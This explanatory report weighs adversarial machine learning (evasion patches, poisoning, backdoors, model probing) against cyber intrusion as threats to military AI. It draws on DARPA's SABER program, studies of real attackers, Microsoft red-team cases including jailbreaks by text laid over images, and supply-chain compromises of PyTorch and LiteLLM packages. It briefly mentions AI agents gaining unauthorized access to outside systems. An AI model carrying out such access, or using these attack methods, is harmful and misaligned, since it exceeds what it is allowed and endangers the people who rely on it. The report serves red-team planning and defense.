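# Cyber Intrusion and Adversarial Machine Learning as Threats to Defense AI

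## Two kinds of attack and where they overlap

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer robots over rough ground and aim gun turrets. An enemy can try to make such a system fail through adversarial machine learning or cyber intrusion. Adversarial machine learning refers both to attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds to inputs and to the study of those attacks. Cyber intrusion is unauthorized access to computers, accounts, software or networks by ordinary hacking methods. The two developed largely separately, and people who test military AI disagree about which deserves more of their time.

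The disagreement matters in practice when someone has to plan a test. Suppose a red team, a group authorized to attack its own side's system to find its weaknesses, has eight weeks with software that finds armored vehicles in drone footage. The team could design printed patterns that make the software miss a tank, or it could try to break into the servers where a contractor trains the software, but it doesn't have enough people to do both properly.

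Many security practitioners would attack an AI system through its servers. The position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) states that "actual attackers use simple tactics" against systems built on machine learning, and that practitioners have therefore given defenses against adversarial machine learning low priority. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories (2025), describes cyber attacks on the AI part of a system as often more practical than mathematical attacks, "assuming cyber access". That is a large assumption, because gaining access is most of an intruder's work.

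By contrast, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) puts the emphasis on the AI-specific features or components of a target. It gave this guidance in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), after a prospective bidder for SABER, its program to build an operational AI red team, asked how hacking an AI-equipped camera would differ from ordinary hacking. DARPA does not base this emphasis on battlefield cases, though. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the program's manager, told bidders that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings.

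The slogan about gradients also supports the case for focusing on servers less than it seems to, because it only contrasts attackers who calculate with attackers who improvise. One of the paper's cases concerns fake web pages that left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). This is a crude attack on a model's inputs and involves no break-in.

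### Models, training and the attacks on them

In this report, a model is a program whose behavior comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The drone's model takes a video frame and returns boxes with labels such as tank, truck or car. To build it, developers collect thousands of frames in which people have marked the vehicles. They then run a training procedure that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels closely match the marks. The remaining mismatch is the model's error.

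The AI pipeline is the chain from sensors and data storage through training and packaging to the model in use. For the drone, that means the cameras, the link that sends footage back, a database, the people and software that sort and label the footage, the computers that train and test the model, and the package sent to the aircraft. The chain often forms a loop, because footage from this month's flights can become next month's training data.

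An adversarial input is an input, digital or physical, designed to make a model give a wrong output. The classic way to design one uses the gradient, which is the calculation of how a small change to each part of an input changes the model's error. Training applies the same calculus to the weights, to push the error down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and pushes the error up by changing the picture. In the Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the simplest versions, the altered frame is

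$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original frame, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the error and $\varepsilon$ a cap on how far any one pixel value may move. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and the method uses only its sign: up or down. To a first approximation the error rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all those entries. A frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three color values each has three million of them. So there are three million tiny shifts, none visible on its own, all pushing the same way. A frame of a tank can look unchanged to an analyst and still come back labeled as a truck.

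Evasion means causing a trained model to miss or misclassify something when it is in use. In the field, the attacker usually cannot alter the drone's image and has to change the appearance of the target instead. A tank crew might fix a panel to the roof of its vehicle, printed with a pattern that misleads the detector overhead. Designing that panel is harder than altering an image file, because the drone's angle, distance and light keep changing. Designers therefore search for a single pattern that raises the detector's average error across many simulated views. Evasion can also be done without a gradient. Bastian's notional picture of attacks on an infrared target-recognition system includes a decoy and camouflage, both of which armies made long before such models existed.

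Poisoning is corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) gives a military example. An attacker gets into the data store used to retrain a vehicle's perception model and alters the data. The model then does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges, so the owner's trials would not reveal the problem.

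A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An enemy who had planted one could make the drone's detector skip any vehicle with a yellow square on its roof. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the model's users will notice the failures. They also observe that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that needs control of data both in training and in use. In this example, the enemy would have to corrupt the training set and later paint the square on the vehicle.

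Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone and reads the weights off its computer has most of that knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. For instance, a buyer of the export version may only be able to feed it pictures and read the labels. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. DARPA plans to experiment with all three and with a fourth level, hidden-box, which presumably means the attacker cannot even query the model.

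In a cyber intrusion, someone might obtain the password of an engineer at the contractor, log in and copy the drone's model file. The steps would be the same for any other kind of file. But because this file contains the model's weights, the intruder can now compute gradients, which can be used to craft adversarial inputs.

Red teaming has a looser meaning in AI than in cybersecurity, which causes trouble when the two communities write a test plan together. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses NIST's cybersecurity definition, in which a red team is a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack. A military red team, for example, might try to stop an autonomous ground vehicle from reaching its goal, using any means an enemy could plausibly have. Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, define red teaming in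 AI as a structured effort to find flaws, "often adopting adversarial methods". A laboratory exercise with full access to the model and no enemy in mind would meet the AI definition but not the cybersecurity one.

### Why "cyber or adversarial" is a poor division

NIST distinguishes the two kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues say that many AI systems are susceptible both to adversarial machine learning and to attacks that look more like traditional cybersecurity attacks, such as attacks on the platform a model runs on. They cover adversarial machine learning and leave the rest to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a reference work on terminology, but it leaves out the most important step for planning a test, which is how the attacker gains access. The attacker capabilities they list include control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code.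 On a military system, an outsider would gain these mostly by breaking in or through a supplier or a disloyal insider.

DARPA complains that most earlier research set aside how the attacker gets the weights and how the attack reaches the model. Researchers often assumed that the attacker had direct access to the inputs and full white-box access to the weights. Their results therefore give an upper limit on what such attacks can do, and it is an open question whether anyone reaches that limit in the field. On this account, intrusion and adversarial machine learning are often two stages of one operation rather than alternatives between which an enemy must choose.

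A better division separates the attack vector, which is the way an attacker gets in, from the attack effect, which is what the attack does once it works. Bastian sets the two against each other in a table with the same two headings on each side: AI, and cyber or electronic warfare. (Electronic warfare is the use of electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or degrade sensors and radio links.) With an example in each cell, it comes out like this:

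| | Vector: cyber or electronic warfare | Vector: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect: AI** | An intruder uses stolen credentials to swap the drone's model file for an altered one. In SABER's scope. | A crew puts a printed patch on a vehicle so that the detector misses it. In scope. |
| **Effect: cyber or electronic warfare** | Ransomware locks the training cluster. Out of scope. | An intruder uses AI to help with a conventional hack. Out of scope. |

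The swapped file and the printed patch belong together because both have the same result for the soldiers relying on the drone, which fails to report a tank. Engineers may lose weeks of work to the ransomware, but the detectors already on drones keep labeling tanks as before. In the AI-assisted hack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target may be a payroll system.

DARPA defines an AI effect as an impact that lets the adversary manipulate the system's output, degrading or denying its operation. Using cyber means to change a vehicle's model weights or sensor input so that it steers wrongly counts as an AI effect, as does stealing weights to design a better attack later. Taking over the steering directly, without touching the AI components, does not count. In answers to bidders, DARPA also accepted tampering with the environment in which the model runs, and even outputs that are correct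 by some objective measure, so long as they produce the intended operational effect. DARPA excludes cyber attacks on the defending team's command-and-control nodes.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Malicious software that slows the drone's onboard computer, so that each detection arrives too late to use, would seem to be an AI effect under those answers, while very similar software on the training cluster would not. The table has no heading for physical means. A printed patch is physical, but it goes under AI because knowledge of the model shaped its design. DARPA's terms are also inconsistent. The solicitation defines an "AI attack vector" as any method that causes an AI attack effect, including cyber methods, whereas in the table the AI vector is the alternative to the cyber one. A test plan that uses the term should specify which meaning applies.

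Even so, the table helps the drone team choose between designing patterns and breaking into servers. Both are vectors toward the same effect, so the team can compare them on a common scale, such as how many tanks the detector misses per week of effort. The team can also combine them by stealing the detector's weights and then using them to design the pattern. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain, and Bastian says no earlier work had coupled physical, adversarial, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks into one.

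### Eight ways into the pipeline

Bastian's slides for bidders also include a diagram of a battlefield AI pipeline with eight numbered points of attack. Only some attacks at these points require a break-in, and for several, whether one is needed depends on the hardware.

1. *Changing the environment to poison training data.* This needs no break-in. If the enemy knows that drone footage goes back into training, its soldiers can dress up trucks as tanks along the flight path. They don't control how the other side labels the footage, and they can't be sure that anyone will train on it. When a bidder asked whether the defenders would be certain to retrain on poisoned data, DARPA promised "no guarantees necessarily".

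2. *Manipulating the sensors directly.* An attacker can often do this from outside. DARPA suggests emitters that disturb a sensor in several parts of the spectrum, subtly enough to work like the pixel changes described above. Altering the software inside the camera is another matter and takes an intrusion, or hands on the hardware.

3. *Corrupting the feed from sensor to data store.* Jamming a radio link takes a transmitter and no password. Replacing good frames with altered ones on a protected link takes keys or an account, which generally means breaking in.

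4. *Entering the database to poison the data.* This one needs a break-in, unless the attacker has an insider. In return the attacker gets what the soldiers with the dressed-up trucks lack, which is a choice of exactly which images to change and possibly of their labels too.

5. *Manipulating the model itself.* Somebody has to be able to overwrite the weights, so this nearly always needs a break-in. The exception runs through suppliers. The diagram includes a "model market", from which developers can take ready-made models, and an attacker who places a poisoned model in such a market can wait for the contractor to fetch it.

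6. *Degrading the inference feed*, the live data that the deployed model works from. Where that data travels by radio, jamming will do. Where the camera and the computer share one airframe and a short cable, an outsider has much less to jam and may have to get into the onboard software or go back to fooling the camera.

7. *Probing the model to extract information about it or to recreate its training data.* An attacker who can send queries and read the answers needs no break-in, and any customer of a commercial cloud service can do that. The same access also serves evasion: Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques can find an input that fools a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Against a web service, a thousand queries is a small job. Against an enemy drone, each query might mean driving a vehicle under it and guessing from its behavior what it concluded.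 A captured drone or a stolen copy of the model would make this far easier.

8. *Adding a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch in the field.* At the moment of use this takes paint or a printer. The trigger does nothing, however, unless somebody has already planted the backdoor, perhaps through the database or the model file. The patch has no such precondition, though its designer will do better with the weights in hand.

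Attacking the database almost always requires a break-in, and attacking the model file requires one nearly as often. The disguised trucks and the printed patch require none. For the sensors, the two feeds and the probing, the need for a break-in depends on the link, the hardware and what the attacker wants to change. Testing only the network will therefore miss several of the eight attacks, while testing only the model's inputs will miss those on the database and the model file, which give an attacker the most control.

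Access is also different from intrusion. DARPA expects its red team to gain access as well as deliver the effect. Its two examples are hacking a sensor to corrupt its images and setting up a patch in the environment. Getting a patch into a drone's field of view is a form of access, and it may require a soldier to crawl across a field at night, which a cyber team's usual measures of difficulty don't cover.

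### Frequency, harm and the value of a test

People arguing about intrusion and adversarial machine learning tend to conflate three questions: which attack is more common, which does more harm, and which is more worth testing.

The practitioners' case is strongest on frequency, but even the researchers who coined the slogan are careful about it. When Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* at a conference, they closed by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answered that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Incident counts also probably miss more adversarial attacks than intrusions. An intruder may leave login records for investigators to find, but when a detector misses a tank, no log records the miss, and the operator has no reason to suspect that a patch caused it.

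Harm depends on how far the effect spreads and on what people do because of it. A swapped model file can reach every aircraft that downloads the update, while an adversarial patch hides only the vehicle it is stuck to. This suggests that intrusion is the graver threat, but not always. If the hidden vehicle is an air-defense launcher, one miss may matter more than a month of lost training time. Vassilev and colleagues describe NIST's notion of risk as combining the extent of the threat with the severity of the outcome, so counting how often attacks occur captures at most one of the two.

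Whether an attack is worth testing depends on what the test would reveal that nobody knows yet, and whether the owner could then fix it. The US Department of Defense already has a multi-stage process for cybersecurity testing, from working out requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but Bastian says that no equivalent exists for AI security. If competent people examined the contractor's servers last spring, a first week of testing printed patterns may reveal far more than another week on the same servers, even if most attackers target servers.

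Smith and Ingram argue that traditional cybersecurity assessments often miss risks specific to AI systems because attackers' objectives have changed. Last spring's testers may have tried to take over the network's administrator accounts without checking whether an ordinary user could quietly relabel a thousand images. If so, they did not test for a cyber attack that affects the AI, which neither an ordinary penetration test nor a laboratory study of adversarial inputs would have covered.

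In the same presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues say that a real attacker picks the cheaper strategy and that a real defender will prioritize the most likely threats. Prioritizing likely threats is a sensible way to spend a defense budget, at least where the possible harms are of similar size. It makes sense for a red team with eight weeks only if nobody has already tested for those threats.

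## What studies of real attackers have found

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients grew out of an argument at a July 2022 meeting of academics and practitioners on the security of machine learning. The meeting was held at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer-science seminars. Some of the practitioners kept saying that real attackers guess, and they weren't worried by the huge literature on adversarial machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for evidence. Later papers often cite their paper for the claim, so anyone planning a test based on it should know what evidence they examined.

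### The cases behind the slogan

One study first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial inputs or gradient calculations. That result is weaker than it sounds, because a failure enters the database only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth reporting. A spam filter that lets one message through is unlikely to be reported. Journalists, users and researchers submit the cases, and the harms include discrimination and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) extracted the database's 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and could link 320 of them to AI vendors in the study. It concludes that most public incidents concern content safety, while vendors and academics mostly work on technical vulnerabilities.

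So the team asked a cybersecurity company for data from a working product, a deep-learning detector of phishing pages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the line between phishing and legitimate that human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers checked 100 of the others by hand and found stretched logos and the crude image edits already described, which were tricks attackers had known for decades.

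This is the best evidence in the paper, since it doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. However, the sample included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker with a copy of the detector could use gradients to keep adjusting a page until the detector passed it with high confidence, and that page would never have reached the experts' queue. Looking at screenshots wouldn't reliably reveal such an attack either, since the changes to the pixels can be too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. On their conference poster, they describe the absence of gradient attacks as a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for something nearly impossible to prove. They call for research on the forensics of adversarial inputs.

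A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), covers part of the blind spot with a hand analysis of 6,000 cases in which detectors failed. These attackers also used fairly simple strategies, such as removing the logo, which defeats a detector that identifies the imitated brand by its logo. But two of the detectors, PhishIntention and Phishpedia, came out of academic research, so the attackers may never have been trying to evade them.

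Another case is Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict draws on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer whose message disappears can't tell which component caught it or whether a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system invisible to its attackers. Black-box attacks that need hundreds of quick, clear answers would be hard to carry out against it.

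How far this applies to a military system depends on the design. If a surveillance drone's detector passes its results to tracking software and then to an analyst, the enemy also faces several layers and gets little feedback. A small attack drone that picks its own target may have one model and no analyst, which makes it much more like the standalone models studied in research papers.

The paper also draws on a contest, whose rules and results appear in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. Nine participants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that seven models each rated them legitimate, which meant a phishing probability below 0.1. A full solution required at least 70 queries. The winner scored all 70 points with 320 queries, and the third-placed team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject. The winner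 was the last of the leading teams to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so query counts alone don't show how long an attack takes.

The contest is weaker evidence about gradients than the paper's title may suggest. Entrants had only black-box access, though a team could have trained a substitute model and calculated gradients on that. The results therefore can't show that an attacker who had the weights wouldn't use them to calculate gradients. Someone with the right expertise could still fool every model on every page without breaking into a server, so the results don't support spending all of a red team's time on servers.

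Crude methods don't always do so well. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) came third in the 2022 contest by obfuscating the pages' source code, scoring 46 of a possible 80 points. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested phishing detectors against twelve evasion attacks. The realistic attacks reduced the detectors' performance by only 3 to 10 percent, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. A reduction of a few percent may be enough for a criminal who puts up thousands of pages, but a tank crew that needs to stay hidden on a particular day would want a more reliable method.

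### What the paper recommends

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that, of 1,549 papers accepted at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses. None measured the human effort an attack takes. Half of the papers released their code.

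Apruzzese and colleagues point out in a poster that researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" for different degrees of attacker knowledge. In one paper the poster quotes, a white-box attacker has the training data, and in another the attacker doesn't. Two success rates with the same label may therefore describe attackers with very different knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who reuses numbers from this literature.

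The review shows what researchers study and can't show what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the findings of all these papers are still significant. But they complain that the papers seldom test anything resembling a whole working system, partly because companies rarely open such systems to researchers.

They argued for four positions at the conference. Threat models, meaning descriptions of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, should cover the whole system, not only the model. They should also include the attacker's costs, including human effort. Industry and academia should cooperate more, for instance through rewards for people who report flaws. Researchers should publish their code, in a culture that treats mistakes as something to learn from. They do not advise defenders to stop testing models, and they see value in defenses that work only against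 attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

### What practitioners report

The best-known survey of companies is now almost seven years old, and the industry has changed since. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and whoever handled security at each of 28 organizations. One security analyst named "spearphishing and malware on the box" as the top threat and said adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic". (Spearphishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.) Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

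The analyst's remark supports the case for testing servers, but other answers don't. The interviewers asked which attack on machine learning would hurt the organization most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model and two chose adversarial inputs. Nobody chose attacks on the machine-learning supply chain or flaws in the software that models depend on, though an intruder could get in through either. Nobody chose physical adversarial inputs either, perhaps because, as Siva Kumar and colleagues point out, the organizations had no physical products like cars or drones.

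Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so the answers partly reflect what people had heard of. The authors suspect that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users. People who know little about a threat are also likely to worry little about it, whether or not it is real.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) found support for that in a survey of 139 practitioners, where those who knew more about the subject worried more about individual attacks. Twenty-four of the practitioners, or 17.3 percent, said somebody had circumvented their AI system or workflow. Five of them described an attack on machine learning, three of which were evasion and two poisoning. Four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency.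 Six reported data breaches that probably had nothing to do with machine learning, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

On a generous reading, ordinary attacks outnumbered attacks on models by two to one among the 24 anecdotes. Even the five attacks on models are doubtful. Two involved autonomous vehicles whose image recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

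One of the poisoning cases fits neither side of the argument, because the people responsible already had access and needed no mathematics. A respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A contractor that sends drone footage out for labeling runs the same risk, and a red team that only broke into servers and printed adversarial patterns would miss it.

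In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. White-box evasion by outsiders was possible in 4.1 percent of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6 percent. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6 percent, but 48.1 percent of respondents adapted third-party models, which gives attackers another opportunity for poisoning. The preconditions for each of the six attack types studied existed somewhere in the sample.

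Black-box evasion papers most often assume that the attacker can send between 100 and 1,000 queries, but the survey also found that only 4.8 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range. Respondents much more often reported allowing fewer than 100 queries, no queries, or unlimited queries.

The 4.1 percent covers only systems whose model an outsider can get without breaking in. Attackers could also use gradients against models they stole or took from captured drones, so the share of systems at risk from gradient-based attacks could be higher.

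The figures are also self-reported and cover only the channels that practitioners know about, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. They also asked how detectable attacks were on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers were normally distributed around 50, and the researchers judged them unusable.

### Microsoft's red team

Surveys depend on what people noticed, while red teams at least know which attacks they tried. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One of the paper's eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better.

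In one operation, the team targeted a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team laid the same instructions over an image. In another operation, the team found an outdated video-processing component in an AI service. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made video file to reach internal resources, a familiar kind of software flaw unrelated to the model. In a third operation, the team combined attacks on the model and the surrounding software. They used carefully worded prompts to learn about a system's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data.

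These examples support testing whole systems, not only the conventional parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage red teams to look for weaknesses in both the model and the software around it. Their report gives no success rates by technique, so a planner can't use it to calculate how many hours to spend on each technique.

Microsoft's testers are also not real attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that real adversaries are more likely to try simple methods, but they rely on the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the two sources aren't independent on that point. Their explanation is that more demanding attacks aren't worth the trouble, because most commercial systems don't give outsiders full access to the model and getting a model to ignore its safety training currently takes little effort. If that is right, attackers may turn to more demanding methods if the simple ones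 are blocked.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues give the most recent statement of the practitioners' view in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026). They drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. (An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, often using other software.) They write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" methods like phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise, and that nobody has yet made large-scale use of attacks optimized against a particular model. They still want defenders to prepare for such attacks because of the harm they could do.

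The sentence cites Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper led by Grosse as its evidence, so it is not new confirmation. Apruzzese and colleagues did not count stolen credentials or compromised suppliers, and the phishing pages they studied were inputs to a detector and did not involve break-ins at an AI developer.

Work on network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic, similarly relies on earlier papers. Both *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cite Apruzzese and others for the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. The 2026 paper adds the sensible reason that outsiders can neither see these models' gradients nor easily query the models. A planner who counted every paper that repeats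 the claim would still overestimate how many studies have checked it.

The main change since 2022 is the rise of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. Pustozerova and colleagues list several officially catalogued vulnerabilities of AI agents from 2025 and 2026, and they plot a growing number of incidents involving language models and agents. Prompt injection is a form of adversarial machine learning because it exploits how a model responds to its inputs, but an attacker can often do it with ordinary sentences. Its rise supports the slogan, since attackers need no gradients, but it also shows that they have taken a strong interest in the model's inputs.

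This matters a good deal to a headquarters that uses a language model to summarize incoming reports, some of which the enemy may have written. The drone team is little affected because its tank detector doesn't take text as input.

Newer counts of "AI security incidents" also need care, because in some recent incidents AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A tally that included these would be a poor measure of how often anyone attacks AI. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorts 753 posts by software developers into 32 kinds of security issue across software, external tools, models and data. The posts show where developers run into trouble, which isn't necessarily where attackers get in.

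### Whether the findings carry over to defense

Almost all of this evidence comes from civilian settings, much of it from fraud and spam. It might mislead a military red team for at least four reasons, and the evidence is only a partial answer to them.

The available studies mostly support the objection that model failures go unnoticed. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine learning. In the vehicle cases in the 2022 survey, owners knew that something had gone wrong but couldn't say whether anyone had caused it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes an incident form that covers whether somebody caused the failure deliberately, with the example of an attacker who kept altering a sample until it passed. In many cases the owner wouldn't know whether the failure was deliberate.

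Slow attacks are even harder to detect. EU law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone recognizes a gradual compromise. Incident counts are therefore probably too low, but nobody knows by how much. Industry, government and civil-society leaders seem to agree that the groundwork for testing systems and handling incidents is missing. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they ranked specifications for red teaming second, and frameworks for responding to and reporting incidents third, among the most cost-effective measures.

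The phishing study suggests that a defense owner could have analysts check the drone frames on which the detector was nearly undecided, rather than rely on complaints. To avoid the study's blind spot, the analysts should also check a random sample of the frames in which the detector confidently found nothing. This wouldn't catch everything, especially if a good decoy fools the analysts too.

States also have different budgets and aims from criminals, but these studies show almost nothing about how that affects their attacks, because none identifies a state attacker. A phishing gang can put up thousands of pages and lose most of them at little cost, so guessing what will get past a detector is a good strategy. A commander hiding a single air-defense launcher may get only one chance, which is a reason to buy or steal the enemy's detector and test patterns against it beforehand, using gradients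 if they help. But a state that can afford this can also afford excellent intruders, so a larger budget doesn't by itself favor either kind of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues grant that any attack will succeed given enough resources. Their argument concerns attackers who have to watch their costs, and an army's costs may differ from a criminal's.

Public studies also can't overcome military secrecy. Armies don't report their failures to the AI Incident Database. Only four of the 28 organizations in the 2020 interviews were government bodies, and three of those gave no satisfactory answer about their tools. Secrecy hides both successful intrusions into military AI and successful patches, so an empty public record doesn't favor one over the other. SABER's program manager said that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, which is perhaps weak evidence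 that no large secret record of them exists. A red team with the right clearances can ask for its own side's incident reports before it plans anything.

Finally, even a complete record of peacetime incidents could understate the threat from adversarial patterns in war. In peacetime, spies have good reason to break into a contractor's network, where they can stay for years. But hardly anyone has a reason to put a working adversarial pattern on a real tank, since the other side might photograph it and retrain its detector. The record would therefore show many intrusions and few patterns even if both armies had stockpiled patterns. In war, an enemy can also capture drones and see which of its own vehicles get hit, which is more feedback than most phishing gangs get.

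## How ordinary intrusion reaches a military AI system

To change what a model does, such as making a drone's detector miss a tank, an intruder in a contractor's network still has to reach something the model is built from or runs on. Smith and Ingram sort these targets into five groups: models, data, the software developers use to build models, the environment in which a model runs, and hardware. Their survey includes both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. A planner has to keep the two apart, because a demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not that any attacker has thought it worth using.

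### Training data

An intruder in the contractor's database may not need to change the images, since Smith and Ingram cite research in which false labels alone planted a backdoor. That makes a labeling company an attractive target. Its staff need permission to change labels, so changes made by an intruder with a stolen account would look like ordinary work in the access records.

An intruder can also alter the code that prepares images for the model. Suppose the training code divides every pixel value by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1. If an intruder makes the drone's copy of that code divide by 200, every frame comes out brighter than the frames the model learned from, and the detector will probably make more mistakes. Checking the stored images and the weights wouldn't reveal the cause, because the intruder changed neither.

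The contractor's tests might not reveal a problem either. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary who manipulates the test data could leave important situations untested. For example, an intruder who had poisoned the winter images in the training set could also delete the winter images from the test set, and the detector would pass.

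Even if an intruder changes nothing, a copy of the training and test sets helps an adversary work out how to make the model fail, according to the chapter. With the drone's training images, an enemy could train a substitute detector, design a pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern also fools the original.

### Software packages and stolen credentials

Developers rarely write all the code for training an AI model themselves. They install packages of other people's code. Each package may need others, which an installer fetches automatically from a public index. The main index for the programming language Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI).

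PyTorch is a widely used package for training models. Its developers release a test version every night, and in late 2022 those versions needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own index. Somebody uploaded an impostor with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Because the installer gave PyPI priority, people who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the impostor instead of the developers' package.

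According to PyTorch's notice, the package contained a malicious program that ran when a user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch didn't load by default. The program gathered the user's name, the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them out hidden in the queries that computers use to look up internet addresses. The developers learned of the attack on December 30. They switched to a package with a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. PyTorch's stable version wasn't affected.

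Smith and Ingram describe this as the work of attackers, but the cloud-security company Wiz (2022) notes that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, so the case is weak evidence of what hostile attackers choose to do. Whatever the motive, a contractor who had installed the package would have had to replace every password and key on the machine.

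There is less doubt about two attacks in 2026 on LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use more than 100 language models through one interface. The first began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which got into Trivy through a misconfigured automated process and then released a malicious version of the scanner. LiteLLM's build system was set to install the newest version of Trivy without checking it, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, and the malicious scanner let the attackers in.

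The attackers stole the credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and uploaded two malicious versions on March 24. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same Trivy compromise.

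The LiteLLM attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident monitor entry, counts 434,000 affected software pipelines in addition to the organizations in its title. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its figures are at best a rough guide to the scale.

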